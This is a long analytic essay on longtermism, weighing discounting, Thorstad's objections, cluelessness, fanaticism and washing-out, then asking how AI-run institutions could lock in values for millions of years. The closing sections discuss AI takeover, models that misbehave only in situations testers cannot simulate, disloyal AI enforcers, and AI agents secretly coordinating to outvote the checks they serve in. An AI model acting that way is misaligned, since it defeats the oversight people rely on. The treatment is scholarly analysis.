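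Greaves and MacAskill describe a zero rate of pure time preference as close to a consensus among moral philosophers. Economists are more divided. In a survey they cite of academic economists with expertise on the subject, 38% agreed with it.

Some economists defend discounting by arguing that governments should follow what citizens want. Beckstead replies that this leaves open what citizens ought to want. Others say that without discounting, the present generation would have to sacrifice far too much for later ones. This looks like a reason to limit how much morality can demand, but it is hard to see why it should make a child's injury less bad because it happens later. Discounting weakens the case for preventing extinction and the case for trajectory changes equally, because most of the benefits of both arrive very late.

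### Thorstad's criticism of the arithmetic

A good constitution benefits a civilisation only while that civilisation survives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that longtermists often account for survival incorrectly. He models only extinction and accepts, for the sake of argument, the longtermist assumption that more happy lives make the world better.

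Thorstad disputes Bostrom's claim that, with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. He points out that this risk is the total over a billion years. To have even a 1-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, so the seemingly tiny reduction might require making each century about 100,000 times safer.

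Thorstad also argues that longtermists ignore background risk. People who survive a pandemic because of good preparation could still die in a nuclear war. He reworks a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who found in one model that biosecurity spending would save a year of life for $18–50. He calculates that the cost would be $7,100–20,000 if the total risk of extinction is 20% per century. If the spending reduces risk only this century, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

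The third mistake on his list is neglecting population dynamics, because a future with room for many people may not contain them.

The point about background risk applies to trajectory changes as well. Suppose the reform would last for a million years if civilisation did, and the policy and the reform face the same risk of extinction each century:

| Extinction risk per century | Value of a successful reform, compared with the policy | Chance of success needed to break even |
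|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 times | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | About 6,300 times | 1 in 6,300 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1 in 100 |
| 20% | 5 times | 1 in 5 |

At 20%, the reform needs better odds than almost any political campaign could offer for a change meant to last a million years. The risk that someone reverses the reform has a similar effect. With a 1% risk of extinction and a 4% risk of reversal each century, a successful reform would be worth only about 20 times as much as the policy. Whether anything could have a risk of reversal that low is a separate dispute.

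Longtermists can reply that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. Even a 1% chance that the risk soon falls to almost nothing would by itself make a successful reform worth about 100 times as much as the policy. That doesn't restore the original odds of 1 in 10,000 unless the reform could last much longer than a million years, which would make the argument depend even more on unlikely and very long futures.

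### Cluelessness

Perhaps nobody can tell which actions make the far future better. Even a shopping trip can delay a stranger and so change which children are born over the following centuries. Greaves and MacAskill think such effects cancel out in expectation, because we have no more reason to expect unforeseen effects to be good than bad.

*On the Prospects of Longtermism*, an article by critics of MacAskill's view, argues that accidental effects are more likely to be harmful because harming people is easier than benefiting them. If so, unforeseen effects might not cancel out, and an ambitious reform could have more of them than a modest one.

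Even a careful planner may be unaware of what matters most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the benefits of science and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. They reply that a person today can still act reasonably on what she knows, while leaving some probability for possibilities she hasn't thought of. That defends her rationality, but it doesn't make her plans more likely to work. The medieval example is a warning about trajectory changes especially. A medieval longtermist who wanted to prevent extinction would have had few useful options, but most people today would still endorse the aim.

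The probabilities can look arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that spending on AI safety would do worse than bednets if the expected number of future people were only 10¹⁴, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and a $1 billion programme removed 0.001% of that chance. A hundred dollars would then save only 0.001 lives. They call these assumptions unreasonable, although they admit the issue is contentious. They are less certain of their answer to people who think we should use a range of probabilities here instead of a single number.

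One response to this ignorance is to choose less specific projects. Beckstead suggests that the best ways to cause good trajectory changes may be indirect, such as improving education, science and political systems. Another is to pay for research, or to save money until better opportunities appear. Greaves and MacAskill mention Benjamin Franklin, who in 1790 invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, to be paid out over 200 years. By 1990 the funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. Such a fund is a small form of lasting control, and its value depends on the people who eventually spend it.

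Cluelessness is also a problem for efforts to prevent extinction, especially for anyone who suspects the future will be bad. But it is worse for trajectory changes, because people who agree that humanity should survive often disagree about which laws or values would make its future better.

### Tiny probabilities

Maximizing expected value can mean taking gambles that will almost certainly fail. In an example from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, one option is certain to save a thousand people, and the other has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Greaves and MacAskill think this worry about fanaticism is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

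Their reply relies on work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. In their argument, a person starts with a guaranteed benefit and is offered a series of trades, each of which slightly lowers the chance of winning and greatly increases the prize. If each trade cuts the chance by 1% of its current value, it falls below one in a million after about 1,400 trades. If her preferences are consistent and she prefers the original benefit to the final gamble, she has to refuse at least one trade. She must then think that a slightly lower chance of winning can outweigh an increase in the prize, however large. This also seems wrong, so avoiding fanaticism requires accepting another implausible view.

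The probabilities may not be so small, at least for governments. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet for that trip isn't fanatical. The 1-in-10,000 chance in the break-even case is a hundred times larger. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI work has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance is far smaller for an individual donor. If $10 billion reduced the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, a $10,000 donation would reduce it by about one in 100 billion.

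Both kinds of longtermism are open to this objection, but how much it matters depends on the project. For example, a legislature drafting a treaty might have a much better chance of changing the world's trajectory than a donor has of preventing extinction.

### Duties to people alive now

Even if lasting influence would do the most good, people might have stronger duties to those alive today. It can be permissible for a parent to save her own child instead of two strangers, and a government has obligations to its citizens. MacAskill accepts that such duties matter. He says his case for improving the future doesn't require consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine whether an act is right.

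Greaves and MacAskill argue that high enough stakes outweigh duties of this kind. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. If longtermist choices have enormous stakes, require only modest sacrifices and violate nobody's serious rights, people ought to choose a near-best option. Greaves and MacAskill don't think this would justify atrocities. In their view, France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

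Some philosophers object that a tiny expected benefit to each of a trillion people can't add up to a reason to neglect one person in serious need. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton who fought in the Second World War would also have made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, and might still have had a duty to fight. But they concede that their examples don't involve giving up a chance to save many identifiable people. Funding AI research instead of bednets comes closer to that, so their answer is incomplete.

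In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley object to governments adopting this argument, because it would lead them to impose extreme burdens on people now living for minuscule reductions in existential risk. They think voters would reject this, and that governments don't need the argument anyway. Using published estimates, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would therefore justify much more spending on prevention, even if future generations didn't matter. They think this spending would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would.

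Preventing extinction and caring for people alive now often require the same actions. This is less true of trajectory changes. People today have strong reasons of their own to prevent a violent coup, whatever happens in later centuries. They have much less reason to oppose an oligarchy that would treat them well but make life slightly worse for everyone born after them. The case against that oligarchy depends almost entirely on its effects on future people. *Thoughts on "trajectory changes"* suggests that these include effects on any right they have to choose their own future.

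## Whether effects on the far future fade away

Many people who accept that civilisation could last a very long time still doubt that anyone alive today can change how well it goes. They think that all laws, regimes and creeds end eventually, so the effects of a reform would "wash out" and leave the world much as it would have been anyway. Extinction looks like an exception, since nobody would be left to reverse it. If this objection is right, longtermists should try to keep humanity alive and leave the quality of the future to the people who will live in it.

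### A constant chance of cancellation

Suppose a reform faces the same chance *h* of cancellation every year. The chance that it survives *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Adding up the chances that it is still in force at the start of each year gives its expected duration:

1 + (1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … = 1/*h* years

A reform with a 1% risk of ending each year lasts 100 years on average. The reform in the break-even case had to last a million years to match a century of slightly better welfare, so its yearly risk of ending could be no more than one in a million.

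*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) models an effect as lasting until some outside event cancels it. For example, a country that adopts a bill of rights may later repeal it, and if it had rejected one, it might have adopted one later anyway. Either event ends the difference that the original decision made. If the yearly chance of repeal is 0.2% and the yearly chance of later adoption is 0.4%, the combined rate is 0.6%, and the decision matters for about 167 years on average. Counting only the risk of repeal would give 500 years.

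Tarsney writes the combined rate as *r*, so the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). He then compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health programme would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is work to prevent extinction, whose effect he estimates very cautiously. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it would raise its chance of surviving those years by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour.

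The results depend heavily on *r* and on whether humanity ever leaves the solar system. The last two columns give the value of the extinction work as a multiple of the value of the health programme:

| Yearly chance of cancellation | Average duration | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
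| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |

The extinction work does better only when the yearly chance of cancellation is below about 1 in 83 million if humanity stays on Earth, or 1 in 7,400 if it settles other stars. If settlers spread in all directions at a steady speed, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time. With *r* as the yearly chance of cancellation, the integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) over all future time is 6/*r*⁴, so making cancellation ten times less likely can make the work 10,000 times more valuable.

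Less cautious assumptions greatly change the first result. If $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much value as it does today, the extinction work would do better even with a 0.6% chance of cancellation each year.

Nobody knows the true rate at which effects fade, and this uncertainty favours longtermism. Suppose a treaty is equally likely to be fragile, with a 1% risk of ending each year, or robust, with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000. Its expected duration is the average of 100 years and 100,000 years, or about 50,000 years. Averaging the two risks instead gives about 0.5% a year, which wrongly suggests a duration of only 200 years. If the treaty is still in force after a thousand years, it is almost certainly robust, and the estimated yearly risk should then be far below 0.5%.

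Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand. He thinks the same about the chance that, if settlement happens, the rate is one in a million or lower. Those two small chances alone make the extinction work worth about 47 times as much as the health programme. He concludes that longtermism survives the objection for people willing to maximise expected value, but may do so only by relying on minuscule probabilities.

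Tarsney's conclusion gives less support to trajectory changes. He suggests that reforms of institutions and values are easier to undo than extinction, and that later generations could more easily achieve them if the first attempt failed. Their effects may therefore be cancelled at a much higher rate. He also suspects the main problem is ignorance. Some features of society might stay fixed for a very long time once they settle, but people may not know which ones or how to influence them.

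### Extinction as an exception

Extinction may be partly reversible. MacAskill guesses that another species would probably rebuild civilisation. If nothing on Earth replaced us, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50% in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. If these replacements would be about as good as human civilisation, preventing human extinction might be worth, for example, 75% less than it first appears.

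The objection also applies to concerns about AI takeover. AI systems that disempowered humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who thinks this would be bad for the long-term future must believe that one lasting civilisation can be predictably worse than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept such a judgement about AI but rule out a similar one about, say, American and Chinese hegemony.

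*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that a consistent sceptic should instead maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from humanity survives. A sceptic with this goal would give no priority to preventing AI takeover, since the AI systems would count as such a civilisation. The position is coherent, but few longtermists hold it.

### Evidence from economic history

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that long-run benefits outweigh short-run effects in far fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. One of his reasons is "rapid diminution", where the probability of a long-term effect falls faster than its size grows. Suppose the long-run effects of an action follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of an effect worth more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and still larger effects add almost nothing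 to the action's expected value.

For evidence on whether real actions follow such a pattern, Thorstad turns to persistence studies, a branch of economics that looks for effects of old events in present-day data. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but half a century later economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

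Economists have also reported some effects that lasted. Societies that adopted the plough may have developed a stronger division of labour between men and women and different norms about having children. The African slave trade may have lowered trust and incomes in the regions it hit hardest, and those effects may continue today.

Thorstad urges caution about such findings because they are rare, other researchers dispute many of them, and most involve events whose immediate effects were comparably important. For example, the slave trade killed or enslaved millions of people, so it was clearly terrible even without considering its effects on the twenty-first century.

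One critic he cites, the economist Morgan Kelly, published a statistical critique in 2019. Neighbouring regions tend to resemble each other in climate, wealth and culture, so a hundred of them provide much less evidence than a hundred independent cases would. A test that treats them as independent can find a link between an old event and present-day incomes only because both follow the same geographical pattern. Kelly's criticism weakens the evidence for persistence but does not show that the effects faded.

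The bombing studies are strong evidence about population and income but weaker evidence about political power. The bombs destroyed buildings and killed people, but the survivors still had their language, their skills and reasons to live in the same places. Thorstad himself notes that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had other important effects, since it ended a war.

Persistence studies also cover too short a period to settle the question. An effect with a one-in-a-thousand risk of being cancelled each year has an 82% chance of surviving for 200 years. If the yearly risk is one in a million, the chance is almost 100%. The two effects are hard to distinguish with two centuries of data, though the second lasts a thousand times longer on average.

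Thorstad uses "washing out" in a narrower sense, for cases where the possible good and bad effects of an action largely cancel out in expectation. The Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better. Thorstad points out that very few studies check forecasts made 20 or 30 years ahead, and he knows of none that check forecasts over centuries outside narrow scientific fields. He thinks that with so little evidence, people should stay close to a starting view on which good and bad effects are equally likely.

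He adds that people can only choose options they are aware of. Treating seventeen particular children for blindness on particular days might improve the whole course of history, but a donor choosing between half a dozen charities would not be aware of that option.

Thorstad accepts that some decisions may escape these problems. His example is the Space Guard Survey, which spent $70 million to track about 95% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. A government reform is harder to defend this way, since people have much less evidence about its effects a thousand years later.

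### Why past regimes ended

The historical record would be more informative if it showed why things changed. Finnveden and colleagues group the causes of political instability under four headings:

- **Outsiders:** The Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign examples can also weaken a regime. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.
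- **Ageing and succession:** A new leader may want different things from the old one, and in a democracy each generation of voters replaces the last.
- **New technology:** Farming led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
- **Revolt:** The army or the security forces may turn against a government, or rebels may defeat them.

The evidence about succession seems to conflict. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when Finnveden and colleagues cited it, found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

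Caplan and Sandberg could both be right, because Caplan is interested in what a state does and Sandberg in how long one person rules it. The Chinese Communist Party stayed in power after Mao died in 1976, but his successors soon opened the economy to private business. The average dictator also faces many dangers besides old age. Suppose that each year he has an 8% chance of being removed by rivals and a 4% chance of dying of old age. He would rule for 1/0.12, or about 8.3 years, on average. Without ageing he would rule for 1/0.08, or 12.5 years, about four years longer. These percentages are invented, but they show why removing one cause of change does little while the others remain.

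The same arithmetic makes lock-in harder to achieve than it might seem when each technology is considered separately. A ruler who prevented ageing, revolt and invasion but still faced a 1% yearly risk of losing power for some other reason would last only a century on average.

### Whether the causes of change could end

In reply to the washing-out objection, MacAskill argues that constant change in the past need not continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a slot. This analogy shows only that a long period of instability can end in stability. Most of the argument depends on whether the particular causes of past change will disappear.

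Past rulers died, could not choose the values of the next generation, and could not build institutions that reliably followed their wishes after their deaths. He thinks AI might remove the third limit by running institutions that preserve their founders' goals, and other technologies might remove the first two. Once people had discovered nearly everything there was to discover, new inventions would also stop disrupting the political order.

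Karnofsky adds two causes of change to those that Finnveden and colleagues list. Governments have never been able to monitor everything that happens in their territory, though better surveillance could bring them closer to it. Most modern governments also don't try to keep society as it is, because voters expect improvement. This might be less true if society became so advanced that there was little left to improve.

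Competition between societies is harder to remove. A critique on *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, emphasises this point, and Karnofsky discusses it. A government with complete control at home could still face attack from abroad, and better technology would help its enemies too. The critique describes a future in which the population grows until nearly everyone has to work constantly just to survive.

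Karnofsky suggests three ways military competition might end, though he doesn't claim that any of them will happen. The first country to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead over the others. Major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to staying out of each other's territory. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

If Hanson is right, today's choices could lose their effects even though the future is predictable. Competition might eventually fill the galaxy with the same hard-working, aggressive beings whether liberal or authoritarian powers win the wars of this century. A full reply to the washing-out objection therefore has to show both that the future will settle down and that it could settle in different ways depending on what people do now.

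Finnveden and colleagues give a more general reason to expect some features of society to settle. A society stays open only if it avoids lock-in every year, so one with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance is one in a thousand, the probability of lock-in is 63% after a thousand years and more than 99.99% after ten thousand.

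The yearly chance of lock-in might not stay fixed, since people could learn to prevent it, although making it permanently unlikely would itself involve some stabilisation. We still can't tell from the argument when society would stabilise. If that happens 50,000 years from now, the effects of today's reforms may have faded long before.

### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers would not have to secure a million years all at once if they reached what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, where they use each period of security to prepare a longer one. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that rulers could first secure a few decades of stability, then use that time to develop better technology and decide what to preserve.

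MacAskill doesn't estimate how often such a plan would fail. Suppose the first term lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the first has a 10% chance of failure. The share of regimes that survive depends on what happens to this chance:

| Terms completed | Total years | 10% risk every ten years | 10% risk every term | Risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
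| 5 | 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | Almost none | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | 10.5 million | Almost none | 12% | 81% |

With a constant risk per term, every regime eventually falls, although 12% last more than ten million years. If the risk halves each term, about 81% of regimes last indefinitely. Those risks are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to only 20%. A regime can have some chance of lasting forever only if the sum of all its future risks is finite. If the risk were instead 10% divided by the term number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), 69% of regimes would survive 20 terms, but none would last forever.

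Even a constant 10% risk per term is a demanding assumption because the terms keep getting longer, so the yearly risk has to fall from about 1% in the first term to about one in 50 million in the twentieth. If the risk per term halves each time, the yearly risk in the twentieth term is about one in 27 trillion. No ruler could achieve that if aliens or some unknown physical event posed a larger danger. With an outside danger of one in ten million a year, even a perfectly managed regime would last no more than ten million years on average, though that is still long enough to matter enormously.

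History offers few signs of risk falling in this way, but rulers have tried to reduce it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives the example of Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 Cathars, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe for good. Religious policy in England was less stable because it depended on who inherited the throne. Mary I burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass.

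AI might give leaders stronger reasons to seek stability. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could speed up technological change and shifts in power so much that leaders would need extra protection to stay safe for even a normal lifetime. If medicine also let them live indefinitely, as MacAskill expects it could, self-interest alone would give them a reason to plan far ahead. He adds that leaving the future open could look reckless to anyone who feared that fascists or communists might take over later.

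Once rulers had done the one-time work of protecting themselves, such as restructuring the government so that it could keep checking its AI systems, extra stability might take little further effort. Finnveden and colleagues admit that it might instead take more effort of other kinds.

### How likely lasting effects are this century

MacAskill thinks it is reasonably likely that events in our lifetimes will have effects that last as long as civilisation does. He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. As a simple example, suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance is 100² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2,500. If events this century moved the chance of the good future to either 79% or 21%, the variance would fall to about 1,660, or roughly a third less. The odds would have changed a great deal, but either future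 would still be possible.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside interference from aliens, but they are estimating only whether such stability is feasible.

All these estimates rely on judgement, and the first two also depend on AGI arriving soon. In 2025, MacAskill cited figures from the forecasting site Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system.

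Other forecasters in 2026 were more cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported a median estimate of 80% that most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. Together, these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Another of its 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, said that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

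Earlier AGI would raise the chance of lock-in this century, but only by a limited amount. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving in time, that lasting institutions would then have a 50% chance of being feasible, and that if they were, someone would have a 30% chance of building them. The overall chance of lock-in would be 12%, and it would rise only to 15% if AGI were certain to arrive in time. The forecasts help estimate the first probability, but there is no comparable evidence for the other two.

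Karnofsky takes lock-in seriously but says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about it, and calls it one of the less developed parts of his argument that this could be the most important century. He thinks most of that argument would hold without lock-in, because even if the future stayed unpredictable for billions of years, this century might still be humans' last chance to shape the transition to a world run by something very unlike them.

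MacAskill's estimate about variance concerns how much this century will settle, not how much people can deliberately improve. Longer lives, for example, could keep cruel rulers in power or give decent ones time to learn from their mistakes.

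## How AI could preserve an institution and its values

In the past, rulers died, their successors often wanted something else, and the officials who carried out their orders had aims of their own. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to overcome all of these problems. They make three claims about a world that has AGI:

- People could keep very detailed records of their values for as long as they liked, with nothing lost.
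- With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AI systems that would pursue those values competently and faithfully, unless something outside the institution stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop.
- If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

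These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues think it possible that hardly anyone would want an institution whose goal they could never change. AI roughly as capable as people would be enough to make such an institution stable, without superintelligence, though this might take some time after AGI arrives.

Suppose the founders of a world federation adopt a constitution with two clauses that nobody may ever amend. One requires officials to win free elections, and the other bans building weapons that could destroy civilisation. To keep these clauses in force for a million years, the founders have to record what the clauses mean, keep the record intact, find enforcers who will follow it, stop the enforcers from changing, and make sure the federation survives disasters and enemies.

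### Storing values in minds

A written constitution leaves many questions open. The Bible's writers still influence the world because they wrote down their views, but they didn't record enough for us to work out what they would have thought about new technologies.

AGI would let the founders store minds as well as documents. One way is whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain that thinks as she would. The federation could then ask copies of its founders how the constitution applies to a new case. Finnveden and colleagues expect newly designed AGI to arrive sooner than brain emulation, so they concentrate on storing AI minds. While the founders were alive, an AI judge could discuss unusual cases with them at length and keep a large amount of data about them to help it predict their opinions later.

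The same method could preserve many other values, such as reverence for a particular religion or obedience to the wishes of one family. This variety matters because if only a few simple goals could last, today's choices would have less influence over which values survived.

Suppose that ten thousand years after an institution's founding, a rich voter makes a thousand digital copies of herself, and they all register to vote. The written clause on free elections doesn't settle whether officials should count their votes. An AI judge could give an answer and explain it. But if the founders never considered digital voters, the judge would be making a new decision, and perfect storage would guarantee only that the same judge was available to make it.

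### Copies and error correction

To keep the judge's data intact, the federation could store several copies and regularly reset each one to whatever most of them contain. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt between checks, independently of the others. With three copies, a majority fails if at least two of them do, and the chance of this is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%

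With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the chance falls to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies makes failure roughly 30 times less likely.

In an online discussion with Finnveden and colleagues, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to protect a petabyte of data (about 8,000 trillion bits) for a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 15 errors a day in every trillion bits, and assumed that the computer resets each bit to the majority value once a day:

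| Copies of each bit | Result over a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of staying correct throughout |
| 3 | Probably a million or more errors in the whole petabyte |
| 5 | About a 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Fire or an earthquake could still destroy a whole site. He therefore added five sites, each with a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and assumed that engineers would replace any lost copy within a day. The chance that there is always at least one site with the data is then about 99.96%. The scheme takes 25 times as much storage as the original data.

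The same reader asked whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that this depends on how much of its data it has to protect. Protecting every bit would put it at a serious disadvantage, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers, would take little storage. His calculation also assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware, because a disk left in a vault for a billion years would decay, however many times it repeated each bit.

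There are more efficient ways to protect data than repeating every bit. The noisy-channel coding theorem, a result in information theory, implies that under certain assumptions engineers can make errors in a long message as unlikely as they want while storing only a fixed multiple of the original data. Calculations need protection too, because an early error can spoil everything after it. A computer can run each step several times on separate hardware and pass on the most common answer. The number of repetitions per step needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs twice as many repetitions per step as one with a million.

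All these methods require digital data. If a stored 1 drifts to 0.9, a digital computer can round it back to 1. An analogue system can't do this, because 0.9 might have been the correct value.

### Shared causes of failure

The calculation for three and five copies breaks down if one event can corrupt all of them. Suppose that, besides the independent 1% risk to each copy, there is a 0.1% chance of an event like this:

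| Copies | Chance of failure from independent errors | Chance of failure including the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

Copies beyond the third barely help, because they don't protect against a cause of failure that all the copies share. Storing them on different continents would protect them from an earthquake, but not from a faulty update that every site installs or a mistake the founders made before anyone copied the file.

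Finnveden and colleagues accept that it is fair to assume small hardware errors are independent, but not larger accidents, such as a meteor hitting a computer. They argue that large accidents are rare and easy to notice, so the institution can replace what it has lost before the next one. This is convincing for earthquakes and meteors, but less so for a software flaw, which could spread to every site long before anyone noticed it.

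Copies of a mind also tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote among them removes random errors, but it makes a shared bias more likely to decide the result. Suppose a clever but flawed argument has a 60% chance of persuading any one copy of the AI judge, even when each copy hears it separately. The majority would accept the argument about 65% of the time with three copies, about 68% with five, and about 98% with 101.

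Error correction can repair data by comparing it with an original, so it can't check a verdict in a case that nobody has judged before. Every copy of the judge could be perfect and still be wrong about what a free election requires.

### Alignment as a condition of lock-in

An enforcer with perfect data might still refuse to enforce the constitution. Finnveden and colleagues call an AI system aligned with an institution's goal if it is good at achieving the goal and fails only by accident. Backups help against accidents, which are unlikely to destroy every copy of everything important, but a disloyal system could deliberately look for a way to do so.

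People might eventually be able to trust AI systems more than human officials, most of whom care about their own survival and status as well as their work. Designers could build an AI system to pursue its task more single-mindedly, test it in simulated crises, and perhaps inspect its reasoning directly. Emulations of the founders would be less suitable, because two copies of the same person might each put her own happiness first and come into conflict.

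Nobody knows how to align AI reliably. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge many arguments that the problem could be very hard, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The systems would not have to be much more capable than humans. A dominant institution could ban unaligned AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and engineers could take as long as they needed to understand them. The systems' values also wouldn't have to match the founders' exactly. A founder might prefer a permanent AI ruler that shared most of her values to a long line of human successors who each changed those values a little.

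The ban on unaligned AI is only useful once the institution is dominant. Before then, its founders might be racing against rivals, which would leave them the least time to be careful when a mistake could be permanent. If companies and governments deploy AGI widely before anyone solves alignment, Finnveden and colleagues think there may be no time to solve it afterwards, in which case they expect misaligned AI systems would probably rule the world. So the future might be locked in even if this step of the argument fails.

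Another reader objected that this optimism conflicts with common warnings that people won't be able to control AI. Finnveden answered that those warnings are about whether people will learn to control AI in time, not whether it is possible. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, who thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future.

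Without such a textbook, developers would have to rely heavily on testing. If tests showed that a model sometimes ignored the limits its developers set, they would know before releasing it that it was a poor candidate to enforce a constitution for a million years. A model that behaved badly only in situations its testers couldn't imitate would be more dangerous, because it would pass every test. Finnveden and colleagues admit that some situations may be too hard to simulate. They suggest supervising the system in those situations or inspecting its reasoning directly.

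Plans that rely on many AI systems checking one another could also fail if the systems cooperated. Suppose an institution tries to isolate a thousand agents, but they find a way to exchange messages and 600 of them agree to break a rule. Those 600 would win a majority vote on whether to break it, and anyone who had assumed the agents were independent would have greatly overestimated their reliability as safeguards.

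One reason for optimism about solving alignment is that AI could do much of the research. Finnveden and colleagues cite a team at OpenAI that, with a lot of work, came to understand a small part of a neural network in great detail. People don't have the time to study every part of a large network this closely, but many copies of an AGI might.

However, the same help could make AI more capable before anyone has made it safe. So it is a better reason to think people could eventually solve alignment than to think they will solve it in time.

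### Value drift and its remedies

Even a loyal AI enforcer might undergo value drift, an unintended change in its goals, as it learns. Error correction ensures that a computer runs a program correctly, but it can't prevent all value drift because a program that learns is supposed to change.

How serious a problem drift is depends on how AI systems store their goals. If a system kept its goals in a separate file that learning never changed, the federation could preserve them by protecting the file with error correction. Finnveden told a reader that the precautions against drift would then be mostly irrelevant, though most of the rest of the argument would still matter. Human values, by contrast, seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so a new experience can change them unintentionally. AI systems' goals might be spread out in the same way.

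People's values change when they are hungry, grow old or face pressure from friends. Designers could build AI systems that don't react in these ways, but the systems would still have to learn new facts to do their jobs. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to keep an institution stable even if the values of individual systems sometimes drift.

For important decisions, the institution could start up a copy of the AI judge exactly as the founders left it, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. The institution could also brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the case.

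Supervision would cover work that requires long experience, such as engineering. An experienced system might drift, so less experienced copies would check its work. They might not understand every decision, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic. For routine tasks, the institution could instead periodically reset systems to an earlier state.

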